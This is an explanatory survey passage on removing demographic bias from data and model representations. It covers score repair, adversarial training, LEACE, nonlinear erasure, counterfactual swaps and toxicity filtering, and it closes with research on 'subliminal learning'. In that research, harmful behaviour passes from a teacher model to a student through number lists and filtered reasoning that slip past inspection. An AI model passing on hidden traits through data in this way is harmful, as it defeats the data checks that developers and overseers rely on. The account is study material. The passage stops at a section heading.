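$$\bar y=F^{-1}\big(F_g(y)\big)$$

Here $F_g(y)$ is the share of group $g$ with a value of $y$ or less, and $F^{-1}$ converts that rank into a value in the common distribution. With two groups, the common distribution lies halfway between them at every rank. In an invented example, women's test scores average 550 with a spread of 100, and men's average 400 with a spread of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two spreads above their group's average, so the repair gives both a score of 625. It keeps the order of people within each group.

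After a full repair, the feature has the same distribution in both groups, so no predictor can guess the group from that feature alone. Combinations of features can still reveal the group, because the method repairs features one at a time. Suppose the employer gives two tests, and half of each group passes each test. Everyone in A either passes both or fails both, while everyone in B passes exactly one. Neither test needs repairing, but the two results together reveal every applicant's group.

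The method also needs values with a natural order. It could repair an applicant's commuting distance but not a postcode, and Feldman and colleagues dropped unordered features from their experiments. To rank new applicants within their group, the employer must also know each applicant's group, so it would have to keep collecting the column it wanted to delete.

A full repair removes the whole difference between the groups, so if women in the example really were better prepared, the repaired scores would hide it. A developer who is unsure whether they were can instead move each score part of the way. Moving the scores halfway would give the woman 687.5 and the man 562.5, which keeps some of the useful information and some of the information about group membership.

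### Training against an adversary

A CV or a photograph has no columns to repair. A neural network first turns it into a representation, using a part called an encoder, and makes its prediction from that. In adversarial training, a second network, the adversary, tries to guess the group from the representation. Training adjusts the encoder to make the main prediction better and the adversary's guesses worse:

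$$\text{encoder's loss}=L_{\text{task}}-\lambda\,L_{\text{adversary}}$$

The adversary's loss is high when it predicts the group poorly, so subtracting that loss rewards the encoder for hiding the group. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to hiding it.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether the information was gone. They trained small networks on about 160,000 tweets to predict either the sentiment of emojis they had removed from a tweet or whether the tweet mentioned another user. The adversary was trained to predict the tweet author's race, gender or age. The race labels were automatic guesses based on dialect and location. The researchers balanced the data so that the attribute was unrelated to the task and random guessing would be right half the time.

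During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%, as intended. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new network of the same design, the attacker, to guess the attribute from the finished representations.

| Task | Attribute | Attacker's accuracy without adversarial training | Attacker's accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
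| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Adversarial training removed some of the information, but the adversary's failure during training did not mean that all of it was gone. An attacker trained afterwards could still recover some, probably because the encoder was no longer changing. When the encoder was trained to predict sentiment, the attacker predicted race with 56.0% accuracy on the original test tweets and 59.7% on new ones. Training against five adversaries at once reduced the accuracy on the original test tweets to 54.8%, but no setting removed the information in every case.

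Adversarial training guarantees very little in practice, because it shows only that one adversary failed against the encoder during training. A stronger predictor, or even an identical one trained from scratch, might still recover the information.

### Removing a direction

A representation can also be thought of as a point in space, and some methods remove an attribute by removing one direction from that space. Early work of this kind used word embeddings, which give each word a fixed representation based on the words that appear near it.

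In 2017, Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan tested whether such embeddings contained human prejudices. One test compared how close male and female names were to words about careers and words about family. According to *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018), they found that embeddings trained on large public collections of text consistently reproduced biases that people show on the Implicit Association Test. They also found that embeddings tended to associate an occupation more strongly with women when women made up a larger share of its workers. *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings* (2019) quotes their conclusion that text contains "recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases".

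Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, had already proposed a remedy. They calculated a gender direction, $g$, from the differences between pairs of words such as "he" and "she", and removed it from every word that is not about gender by definition:

$$w'=w-(w\cdot g)\,g$$

Here $w$ is the word's representation, $g$ is the gender direction, scaled to length 1, and $w\cdot g$ measures how far the word lies along that direction. The method also made each neutral word equally close to both members of pairs such as "he" and "she". People then rated analogies that the embedding produced. Before the change, ten raters called it a stereotype to pair "midwife" with women and "doctor" with men. Afterwards, the pair most often called a stereotype was "hostess" and "bartender", by eight raters.

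Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that much of the pattern had survived. They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards each gender before the change and grouped all 1,000 into two clusters by closeness. The clusters matched the words' original gender with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before the change. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 such words predicted the original gender of 4,000 others with 88.88% accuracy, down from 98.25%. Another method, which trained embeddings from scratch to keep gender in a single number that users could then drop, did no better overall, with 85.6% accuracy for the clusters and 96.53% for the classifier.

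Gender information remains after the gender direction is removed because neighbouring words move together. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A program that screens CVs could learn to reject people based on such words without using the gender direction.

Some of the associations that survived came from what the words mean rather than from stereotypes. The most female words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", for example. But the experiment does show that removing the difference between "he" and "she" doesn't remove gender. The boundary between the two clusters was flat, so even the simplest kind of predictor could have separated most of the words.

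### Equal averages

A linear predictor multiplies each number in a representation by a weight and adds up the results. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that no linear predictor of group membership can do better than one that ignores the representation if, and only if, the average representation is the same in every group. To defeat every linear predictor, a method therefore has to remove only the differences between these averages. This holds for all convex loss functions, including those developers normally use to train linear models.

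The proof uses the fact that a linear predictor's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average representation, so groups with the same average representation have the same average score. With a convex loss, replacing every score with that average never increases the expected loss, so a predictor that gives everyone the same score does at least as well. If the average representations differ, a predictor whose scores vary slightly along the direction of the difference has a lower expected loss than the constant one.

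Many changes would make the averages equal, so LEACE picks the one that alters the representations least, measured by average squared distance. For two groups, the formula comes to:

$$r(x)=x-\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

Here $x$ is a person's representation, $\mu$ is the overall average, and $\delta$ is the difference between the two groups' averages. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much each number in $x$ varies and how the numbers vary together. The numerator measures how strongly $x$ indicates one group. LEACE moves $x$ along the line between the two averages until that score is zero. Developers need to know people's groups to calculate $\delta$, but not to apply the formula to someone new.

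Belrose and colleagues applied this to BERT's representations of short biographies. They trained a linear classifier to predict people's professions from these representations, and measured bias by comparing how often it identified the correct profession for women and for men. Erasing gender reduced the typical gap between these rates from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they retrained the classifier on the erased representations, the gap rose again to 0.158, even though no linear predictor could distinguish women from men using those representations.

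Nonlinear predictors may still recover the attribute. In the two-test example, half of each group passes each test, so the groups' averages are already equal and LEACE would change nothing. A linear predictor that adds up the results learns nothing about the group, but a program that checks whether the two results agree identifies everyone's group.

Real representations contain a lot of this kind of information. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to four image models' representations of celebrity face photographs, testing 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones. They scored predictors on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the data used to calculate the change, a linear predictor scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new photographs, linear predictors averaged 0.538–0.554, but small neural networks averaged 0.863–0.903.

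Linear erasure can still have a large effect on a language model. Belrose and colleagues removed information about parts of speech, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, at every layer of several models. The prediction loss of one version of LLaMA rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, but stayed at 0.69 when they removed the same number of random directions. The model evidently relied on information that LEACE can remove. Belrose and colleagues suspected, though, that hiding an attribute from every possible predictor would damage the rest of the representation, unless the person erasing it knew in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could contain the attribute in encrypted form.

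### When the attribute and the target are related

Making the groups' averages equal has a cost when the attribute is related to what the model should predict. Suppose the employer has a linear score that averages 1 for people marked suitable and 0 for everyone else, in both groups. Because managers marked 50% of A and 30% of B as suitable, the score averages 0.5 in A and 0.3 in B. One way to make the averages equal is to add 0.2 to every score in B:

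| | Marked suitable | Marked unsuitable | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Group B, before | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Group B, after | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The score no longer reveals the group across all applicants, but it does reveal it among applicants with the same label. The score is also less useful, because suitable people in A are now only 0.8 points ahead of unsuitable people in B on average, down from 1. If scores vary around these averages, the model will confuse such people more often.

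He and colleagues prove that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. If the attribute and the target are related, a linear score can't at once have equal averages across the groups, contain no information about the attribute among people with the same label, and average higher for suitable people. This also helps explain the result with biographies, where LEACE equalised the averages for women and men across all professions together, which left room for differences among nurses or among surgeons.

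A medical example shows how much can be lost when an attribute is erased. He et al. used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The model had to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to erase was whether the X-ray showed a chest tube, which means the patient has had treatment. About 88% of the X-rays with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

Before erasure, a linear model, the kind LEACE guards against, detected collapsed lungs with a score of 0.907, where 0.5 is chance. After LEACE, its score fell to 0.731, and it detected treated cases less well than untreated ones. A small neural network's score fell only from 0.918 to 0.897, because it could still use information that the linear model could not. Some information about the tubes also remained. A predictor given the diagnosis could still identify which patients had one, though its score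 fell from 0.870 to 0.771.

He and colleagues then equalised the averages separately among patients with a collapsed lung and among those without, rather than across all patients. The linear model's score recovered to 0.865, and tubes were about as hard to detect among patients with the same diagnosis as they had been after LEACE. This version deliberately keeps the association between tubes and diagnoses, so it would not suit someone who wants demographic parity. It also helps mainly when the attribute and the target are strongly related. Across the celebrity photographs, where most pairs were weakly related, the improvement was too small to pass the researchers' statistical test.

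A developer may not know what others will use a representation for. Sharma and colleagues point out that guaranteeing fair results for every possible task would require the groups' distributions to be almost identical, which they call absurd.

### Erasing against any predictor

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) still described erasing a concept so that nonlinear predictors cannot recover it as largely an open problem. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a method that guarantees perfect erasure, but only when the set of possible representations is finite and the frequency of each is known. These frequencies are hard to estimate from a small dataset.

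More recent methods come close to complete erasure in experiments. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, use a measure of dependence that is zero only if the representation and the attribute have no relationship, linear or nonlinear. Their method, Obliviator, trains a series of encoders to gradually reduce this measure while trying to keep other information. After the best earlier methods, nonlinear predictors could still guess gender or race 8–14 percentage points more often than chance. After Obliviator, their accuracy was close to chance.

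How much accuracy was lost depended on which language model produced the representations. Erasing gender from biographies noticeably reduced accuracy at predicting professions with BERT and GPT-2, but the drop was mild with a newer DeepSeek model, provided the encoders could also learn from the profession labels. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off partly reflects how a particular model mixes up gender and profession, and not necessarily a real-world link between them.

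Better representations may prevent some of the loss in accuracy, but they can't prevent all of it. Complete erasure forces demographic parity, which in the employer's table means disagreeing with at least 100 of the 1,000 records. Akbari and colleagues also found that erasing race reduced accuracy more when they skewed the data so that 80% of happy tweets, but only 20% of sad ones, were in African-American English. They attribute this to poorer estimates of dependence. The proof by He and colleagues suggests another reason, since skewing the data also ties race more closely to sentiment.

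Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) take a simpler approach in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. An encoder turns the original representation into a new one, and a decoder tries to rebuild the original from the new representation plus the person's gender. Because the decoder gets gender separately, the new representation doesn't need to contain gender. Training penalises errors in rebuilding the original and any dependence between the new representation and gender.

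This method, which doesn't use profession labels, made gender nearly unrecoverable from BERT's representations of biographies. Predictors then guessed gender correctly about 56% of the time and profession about 74% of the time. At the same level of erasure, Obliviator kept profession accuracy at about 61% when it used profession labels and 56% when it didn't.

The decoder can also change an attribute instead of erasing it. Given the new representation of a woman's biography and the instruction "male", it estimates what the original representation would have been if the biography had been about a man. Researchers call this steering. Simai and colleagues used the same idea to make a language model's replies to provocative prompts less toxic. At a moderate strength, the average toxicity score fell from 0.163 to 0.074 with little loss of fluency. At three times that strength, it fell to 0.018,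 but the text became much less fluent and strayed further from the prompt.

Simai and colleagues prove that if the decoder rebuilds the original perfectly and the new representation is independent of the attribute, no predictor can recover the attribute from that representation, and all other information is preserved. Training may not achieve either condition. The proof also assumes that the attribute is independent of everything else worth keeping. This is not true of the biographies, because most nurses are women, so a representation that preserves someone's profession also contains some information about their gender. In a simulation, weak links of this kind did only slight damage. The method worked well on the biographies with the predictors that Simai and colleagues tried, but the theorem does not guarantee the same result with every other predictor.

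## Does filtering or rewriting text change a language model?

Text has no gender column to delete or label to correct, so a developer who wants to change what a language model learns from it has to change the text itself. Experiments show that this can change the model's behaviour. The size of the effect depends on when in training the developer uses the changed text and on what they do to the model afterwards.

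### Three ways to change text

Developers can filter out documents or sentences that contain a blocklisted word or that a classifier rates as toxic. They mostly do this before pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text. Resnik's argument that bias is inevitable does not cover a model trained on text filtered this way.

Counterfactual data augmentation adds copies of sentences in which the words for one group are swapped with those for another. Suppose a collection has 100 sentences about nurses, 80 with "she" and 20 with "he". It also has 100 about engineers, 10 with "she" and 90 with "he". If a developer adds a swapped copy of every sentence, each job appears 100 times with each pronoun, and the pronoun no longer indicates the job. Researchers mostly test this method in fine-tuning, a shorter stage in which developers train an already trained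 model further on a much smaller collection.

A developer can also rewrite a passage in place or annotate it, for example by adding a toxicity score to the end of each sentence so the model can learn the difference between toxic and harmless text. Both are possible at either stage.

Most studies test only fine-tuning because pretraining a large model costs too much, so the models they test have already learned stereotypes from far more text than the researchers change. Such a study can show whether a small amount of altered text undoes a bias, but not whether a model pretrained on altered text would have learned the bias. *Position* cites recent work suggesting that biases from pretraining persist through fine-tuning.

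### Retraining part of a model's history

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested changes to pretraining text without doing a whole pretraining run. They used OLMo 2, a family of language models whose developers published the training text, its exact order and copies of the model saved during training. The researchers took a saved copy, altered the text that came next, and repeated that stretch of training. They compared the result with a model that repeated the same stretch on the original text.

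In one experiment, Nadkarni and colleagues studied gender bias in how a model decides whom a pronoun refers to. In "The mechanic phoned the nurse because she needed medical advice", "she" is the mechanic, but a model that relies on stereotypes may choose the nurse. The researchers found the documents that mentioned the professions from their test sentences and swapped the gender of the pronouns in those documents. They did this for two versions of OLMo 2, one with about 1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and one with about 7 billion.

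| Model | Bias to reduce | Test items | Documents changed | Text changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Pro-male | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| 1 billion | Pro-female | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| 7 billion | Pro-male | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| 7 billion | Pro-female | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

The swaps reduced the bias in both models, although they changed less than 1% of the words and word fragments in the text. Nothing else about the training differed, so this is better evidence that the text caused the bias than a correlation would be. However, the tests were small. With 18 items, one changed answer moves the score by more than 5 percentage points.

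Chance also affects the results. When the researchers repeated a stretch of training from the same starting point, on the same text in the same order, they got a different model. They attribute this to noise from splitting the work across many processors. They therefore trained several times on each version of the text and compared averages. In their experiments on factual questions, the standard deviation across identical runs was as high as 7.2 points.

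They also concluded that the documents they matched to a behaviour, whether a bias or a piece of knowledge, do not fully explain it. The clearest figures come from the experiments on facts. To stop a model from learning that Paris is the capital of France, for example, they replaced every document in that stretch that mentioned both Paris and France. Models learned fewer of the targeted facts, but their accuracy stayed 31 to 67 points above that of always guessing the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned *either* name stopped the learning completely, but it meant replacing 17–44% of the documents.

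The models may have learned part of each fact from earlier text, or by connecting several documents that each contained a piece of it. They could learn gender associations in the same ways. If "she" never appears near "nurse" in one stretch of training, a model may still have learned the link from an earlier one, or may pick it up from sentences about midwives and carers. Swapping pronouns near a list of professions would leave both sources in place.

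The retrained stretches were also short, at 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger, and came early in pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reduction in bias would last until the end of pretraining.

### Less biased text, mixed results

Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, tested the more usual approach, fine-tuning. Their team, led from the Fraunhofer Institute in Germany, built a system that measures how often a text mentions each group, removes strongly worded stereotypes, and then swaps group terms to even out the mentions. For $M$ groups, where group $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$ of the mentions, the measure is:

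$$DR=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left|p_i-\frac1M\right|$$

The collection contained 592,243 male words, such as "he" and "father", and 235,461 female words. Male words made up 71.6% of the total, 21.6 percentage points more than an equal share, so the score was 0.216, where zero means equal numbers of each.

The researchers tried two ways of swapping gendered words. The simple method replaced words from a list, and the careful one used a language model to check that the new sentence was grammatical and made sense. In a sample of 100 sentences, a human judge found that the simple method was right about whether and how to swap 40% of the time, and the careful one 77%. The simple method changed 38% of the sentences that mentioned gender and lowered the score to 0.121. The careful method changed only 16% but lowered the score further, to 0.080. The simple method seems to have swapped too many male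 words for female ones. It changed about 190,000 sentences, and if each change turned at least one male word into a female one, female words must have become the majority.

Careful swapping worked much less well for age and religion, reducing the score by only 6% and 7%. A sentence about an engineer often contains "he" or "she" for purely grammatical reasons. But writers seldom mention someone's religion unless it matters to their point, so few sentences that mention it still make sense after a swap.

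Görge and colleagues then fine-tuned three models, with 0.6, 1 and 8 billion parameters, on the text they had altered for gender. They also fine-tuned each model on the original text, a comparison that many earlier studies had left out. The results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, show why it matters:

| Test (unbiased score) | Before fine-tuning | Original text | Simple swaps | Careful swaps |
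|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedditBias (0) | −4.75 | −1.16 | −1.41 | −1.55 |
| CrowS-Pairs (50%) | 64.1% | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.5% |
| BBQ (0) | 0.112 | 0.016 | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| HONEST (lower is better) | 0.147 | 0.124 | 0.117 | 0.121 |

Fine-tuning on the swapped text reduced bias on all four tests, but fine-tuning on the original, biased text reduced it more on three of them. Comparing only the first and last columns would therefore overstate the effect of swapping. The smaller models gave similarly inconsistent results. Fine-tuning also lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a general test of common sense from 60% to about 54%, whichever text it used.

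They offer three explanations. Their collection of 18.7 million tokens (words or fragments of words) may have been too small to override what the models had learned in pretraining. They had swapped in only one direction, from male to female. Existing tests of bias also measure different things and agree poorly. CrowS-Pairs, for instance, checks which of two sentences a model assigns a higher probability, while HONEST checks for toxic language in the text it generates.

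A simpler test of their own helps to choose between these explanations. They had each model complete sentences such as "The nurse is a …" 2,000 times, half of them about jobs stereotyped as female and half about jobs stereotyped as male. Converting their scores for the 8-billion model into the female share of the gendered words it produced gives:

| | Before fine-tuning | Original text | Simple swaps | Careful swaps |
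|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs stereotyped as female | 71% | 60% | 85% | 74% |
| Jobs stereotyped as male | 21% | 20% | 64% | 47% |
| Difference | 50 points | 40 points | 21 points | 27 points |

The altered text clearly affected the model, so the size of the collection can't be the whole explanation. It made the model write about women more often for both sets of jobs. It also reduced how much the job influenced whether the model wrote about a woman, and that influence is closer to what people usually mean by a stereotype.

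One-sided swapping should have this effect. Suppose a developer in the earlier example replaces half of the sentences containing "he" with versions containing "she". The female share rises from 80% to 90% for nurses and from 10% to 55% for engineers. The difference between the jobs halves, from 70 points to 35. But on a test that scores each job by its distance from 50%, the score for engineers would improve and the score for nurses would get worse.

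The difference between jobs also shrank in the two smaller models, compared with fine-tuning on the original text. But in the smallest model, simple swapping pushed the female share to 98% for one set of jobs and 85% for the other. The study therefore found a real effect on stereotyping that the standard tests mostly missed, but simple swapping also introduced a new bias. Small differences on the standard tests deserve little weight because the study reports only one score for each model and text, and doesn't report how much scores vary between runs.

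### Swaps that read more naturally

Results may also be weak because swapped sentences are often poor English. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) swapped the gender words in a collection of news commentary, then had a larger language model than the one they wanted to correct rephrase each sentence with more context. They discarded the 30% of sentences whose meaning the smaller model was least certain about, and fine-tuned it on the rest.

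The largest of the five models tested had about 1 billion parameters. On StereoSet, an unbiased model ranks the stereotyped version of a sentence higher 50% of the time. A second score is the percentage of cases in which the model ranks a meaningful sentence above a meaningless one.

| | BERT: stereotyped | BERT: meaningful | GPT-2: stereotyped | GPT-2: meaningful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 60.0% | 79.9% | 63.2% | 77.5% |
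| Ordinary swaps | 58.6% | 68.4% | 57.3% | 69.6% |
| Rephrased swaps | 57.8% | 78.7% | 56.1% | 75.3% |

Rephrasing preserved most of the models' language ability, which ordinary swapping damaged. This comparison is fair because both sets of models were fine-tuned on swapped text. The evidence about bias is weaker because Parihar and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on the unaltered news commentary. Some of the drop from 63.2% to 56.1% may therefore come from fine-tuning itself, as it did in the Fraunhofer study. When they then trained the models for practical tasks, such as identifying people's professions from biographies, rephrased swaps reduced bias about as much as ordinary ones on most tests.

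The two studies are therefore compatible. Görge and colleagues might well have reported similar success if they had compared their models only with the originals. The rephrased text was written by another model, so it may also carry that model's traits.

### When toxic text made a model easier to correct

Filtering toxic text out of pretraining data may make a model worse at recognising such text. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by pretraining models with about 1 billion parameters. Each model's training data included the same amount of text from C4, a filtered collection of web pages. The researchers added posts from 4chan, a largely unmoderated forum, to make up between 0% and 25% of the total, and trained two models on each mixture.

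As expected, models trained on more 4chan posts generally wrote more toxic text. Li and colleagues then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. They added an instruction to the prompt, trained models on examples of good answers, and trained models on preferences between answers, collected from people or programs. They also tried steering, which shifts a model's internal representations away from a direction associated with toxicity while it generates text. The table gives toxicity from 0 to 100 for prompts about 13 demographic groups, with the model's prediction loss on ordinary web text in brackets.

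| | No 4chan posts | 10% 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 41.4 (2.60) | 49.5 (2.62) |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 (2.62) | 29.1 (2.62) |
| Training on good answers | 39.3 (2.68) | 37.6 (2.71) |
| Training on preferences | 38.9 (2.71) | 27.5 (2.73) |
| Weak steering | 36.3 (2.63) | 16.3 (2.65) |
| Strong steering | 19.8 (2.88) | 2.6 (3.23) |

With every correction, the model trained with 4chan posts ended up less toxic than the one trained without them. The lowest toxicity came with a rise in loss from 2.60 to 3.23, which is equivalent to going from about 13 equally likely options for the next token to about 25. The result for weak steering is more useful, because it left the 4chan model less toxic than strong steering left the other model, with hardly any increase in loss. The benefit of steering shrank when 4chan posts made up more than 10% of the training data.

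Their explanation concerns how models store concepts. A model represents far more concepts than it has numbers in a representation, so the directions for different concepts have to overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, with length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other:

$$E_i=\max_{j\ne i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

Three concepts spread as evenly as possible in a two-dimensional space each have an entanglement of 0.5. Moving a model one unit away from "toxic" therefore also moves it half a unit along the direction for an unrelated concept, which damages its writing. In a tiny artificial model, concepts that appeared rarely in training were more entangled than common ones, and adding examples reduced their entanglement. The evidence from the real models is more modest, since simple classifiers used to detect toxicity from parts of the models' representations were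 on average only about 1 percentage point more accurate for the model trained on the most 4chan posts.

Annotating the training text had less consistent effects. The researchers tested an earlier method that began each passage with a sentence saying whether it was toxic, and later asked the trained model for a non-toxic post. This lowered toxicity to 19.0 on the prompts in the table. On a second set of prompts, toxicity was 30.1, barely below the 31.2 of an uncorrected model.

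These results don't make a general case against filtering. The models were small, and automatic toxicity ratings can miss prejudice expressed politely. The benefit also lasts only while the steering is on, so anyone who can download such a model and switch the steering off has a more toxic model than filtering would have produced.

Filtering seems to work better when the aim is to keep a model from learning something. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about hazardous biology before pretraining. The resulting models learned less about the subject and were harder to teach it later, although they could still use such information when it was in the prompt. *Position* lists this work among methods more robust than fixes applied after training.

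Recognising insults helps a model avoid them, but a model doesn't need to know how to make a pathogen to avoid explaining it. Hazardous biology also appears in relatively few documents, while gender appears almost everywhere. The experiments on OLMo 2 suggest how much text a developer might have to remove to eliminate an association completely.

### What filters remove

Filters can also introduce bias if they remove text about some groups more readily than text about others. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four filters, two word lists and two trained classifiers, on sentences from about 100,000 English web documents.

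The differences between groups were largest for a list of sexual words that the creators of C4 had used. It flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people (people who are not transgender). For women and men, the figures were 61.4% and 47.3%. The list flagged 99.3% of sentences about Central Americans, while the two classifiers flagged 8.1% and 0.4% of the same sentences. A list of slurs contained none aimed at transgender people, so it flagged slightly fewer sentences about them than about cisgender people.

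Stranisci and colleagues calculated these percentages only among sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. Suppose there are 1,000 sentences about men and 1,000 about women, and the word list flags 47 of each. If the four filters together flag 100 of the sentences about men and 77 of those about women, the list accounts for 47% of the flagged sentences about men and 61% of those about women, even though it flags both groups equally often. The audit therefore shows that the sexual word list accounts for a larger share of the flagged text about women and transgender people, but not how much more likely that text is to be removed from a collection overall. Measuring that would require rates among all the sentences.

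Two linguistics students also judged 500 of the sentences and agreed on 85% of their judgements. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters had flagged, including a review that praised the character of an African-American drag queen. The researchers had deliberately chosen more sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so the share of mistakes among all flagged text may be lower.

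The filters also missed harmful text. Of the sentences that none of them flagged, a separate safety model classified 2,948 as toxic or as harmful in how they represented people.

The audit covers text *about* these groups, but Stranisci and colleagues cite two studies of text *by* them. In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues found that blocklists of this kind removed non-pornographic writing by gay and transgender people and by sex educators. The same year, Albert Xu and colleagues found that filtering out identity terms can make a model work less well for the communities those terms describe. A filter meant to remove prejudice against a group can leave the model with too few examples of how members of that group write.

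### What a decisive experiment would need

None of these studies settles how much changing the text before pretraining would reduce bias in a finished model. Nadkarni and colleagues changed pretraining text but followed the models only briefly. Görge and colleagues and Parihar and colleagues changed only the text used after pretraining. Li and colleagues trained models from scratch, but varied toxicity rather than stereotypes.

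A better experiment would pretrain models on the original text, on filtered text and on text with swaps in both directions. It would also need a control with the same number of random changes, since any editing may affect a model. All the models would then get the same later training, because that stage reversed the ranking in Li's experiment. The tests would need to measure the overall share of men and women separately from the difference between jobs, and check whether the models still worked equally well for the people whose text a filter tends to remove.

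Each version of the text would need many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ between two versions, when identical runs vary with a standard deviation of $s$, researchers need about this many runs of each:

$$n\approx16\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

If $s$ is 3 percentage points, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 16 runs per version. With three runs per version, the smallest difference that can be detected reliably is about 7 points.

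For small models this is feasible. Li and colleagues pretrained each of theirs in under 12 hours on 16 processors, so 64 such runs would occupy the same machines for about a month. The main obstacle is that nobody can yet predict a large model's bias from a small one's. It would help to test several sizes and to vary the share of sentences swapped. *Position* describes why varying the share is necessary. A developer who wants a picture generator to show women in a profession at their actual rate can't achieve this simply by matching that rate in the training data.

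## Can a trait survive in data that no longer mentions it?

A language model can pass a preference to another model through text that never mentions that preference. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In one experiment, a model with a preference for owls (the teacher) generated only lists of numbers, and a second model (the student) developed the same preference after training on them. If this happens with data in general, a developer could remove every visible reference to a trait from a dataset and still pass the trait on to a model trained on it.

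### Owls in the numbers

Researchers give one copy of a model a trait, either by fine-tuning it or through a standing instruction such as "You love owls". This copy, the teacher, then continues sequences of numbers, writes code or reasons through mathematics problems. A filter discards any output that refers to the trait. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining outputs, without the instruction, and ask it questions such as "What's your favorite animal?"

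In the version with numbers, students built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release for the study's publication in *Nature*. Students whose teacher had no favourite named that animal or tree 12% of the time. They had also trained on numbers, so that alone can't explain the difference.

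Harmful behaviour also passed from teacher to student. When a teacher model gave harmful answers on many subjects, students trained on its numbers did the same, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The same thing happened when students were trained on the teacher's written reasoning, although the researchers had kept only reasoning that was correct and looked harmless. Students of well-behaved teachers did not develop the harmful behaviour.

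The trait does not seem to survive through references that the filters missed. Cloud and colleagues read many examples and asked language models to look for the trait, but neither method found it. Stronger evidence came from changing the student model. Numbers written by GPT-4.1 nano affected a student built on GPT-4.1 nano but not one built on Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If the numbers had contained a reference to owls that models in general could recognize, they should have affected both students. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o influenced each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same starting point.

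### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a student takes one sufficiently small training step towards imitating its teacher's outputs, on any inputs, its weights, or parameters, move towards the teacher's. This holds when the student starts with the same weights the teacher had before acquiring the trait.

A toy model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how this can happen. Its answer to a question about numbers is $a+b$, and the strength of its preference for owls is $a$. The teacher and student both start with each weight at 1. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its $a$ to 1.2, so its answer about numbers becomes 2.2 instead of 2. The student is then trained only on the 2.2. Both weights affect that answer equally, so training raises both to 1.1. The student's preference for owls therefore rises half as much as the teacher's did, even though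 the student never trained on a question about owls. A differently built student might learn to produce 2.2 by changing weights that don't affect its preference for owls.

For a student that minimises squared error, the general argument is short. Let $\Delta$ be the small change in weights that made the teacher, and let $J$ describe how the outputs on the training inputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. A training step of size $\eta$ changes the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, and the overlap between that change and the teacher's is:

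$$\Delta\cdot(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher. But the step may be far too small to change any answer, and real training takes thousands of steps. The theorem therefore explains why shared weights help pass on traits, but not which traits will be passed on or how strongly.

### The few tokens that carry the signal

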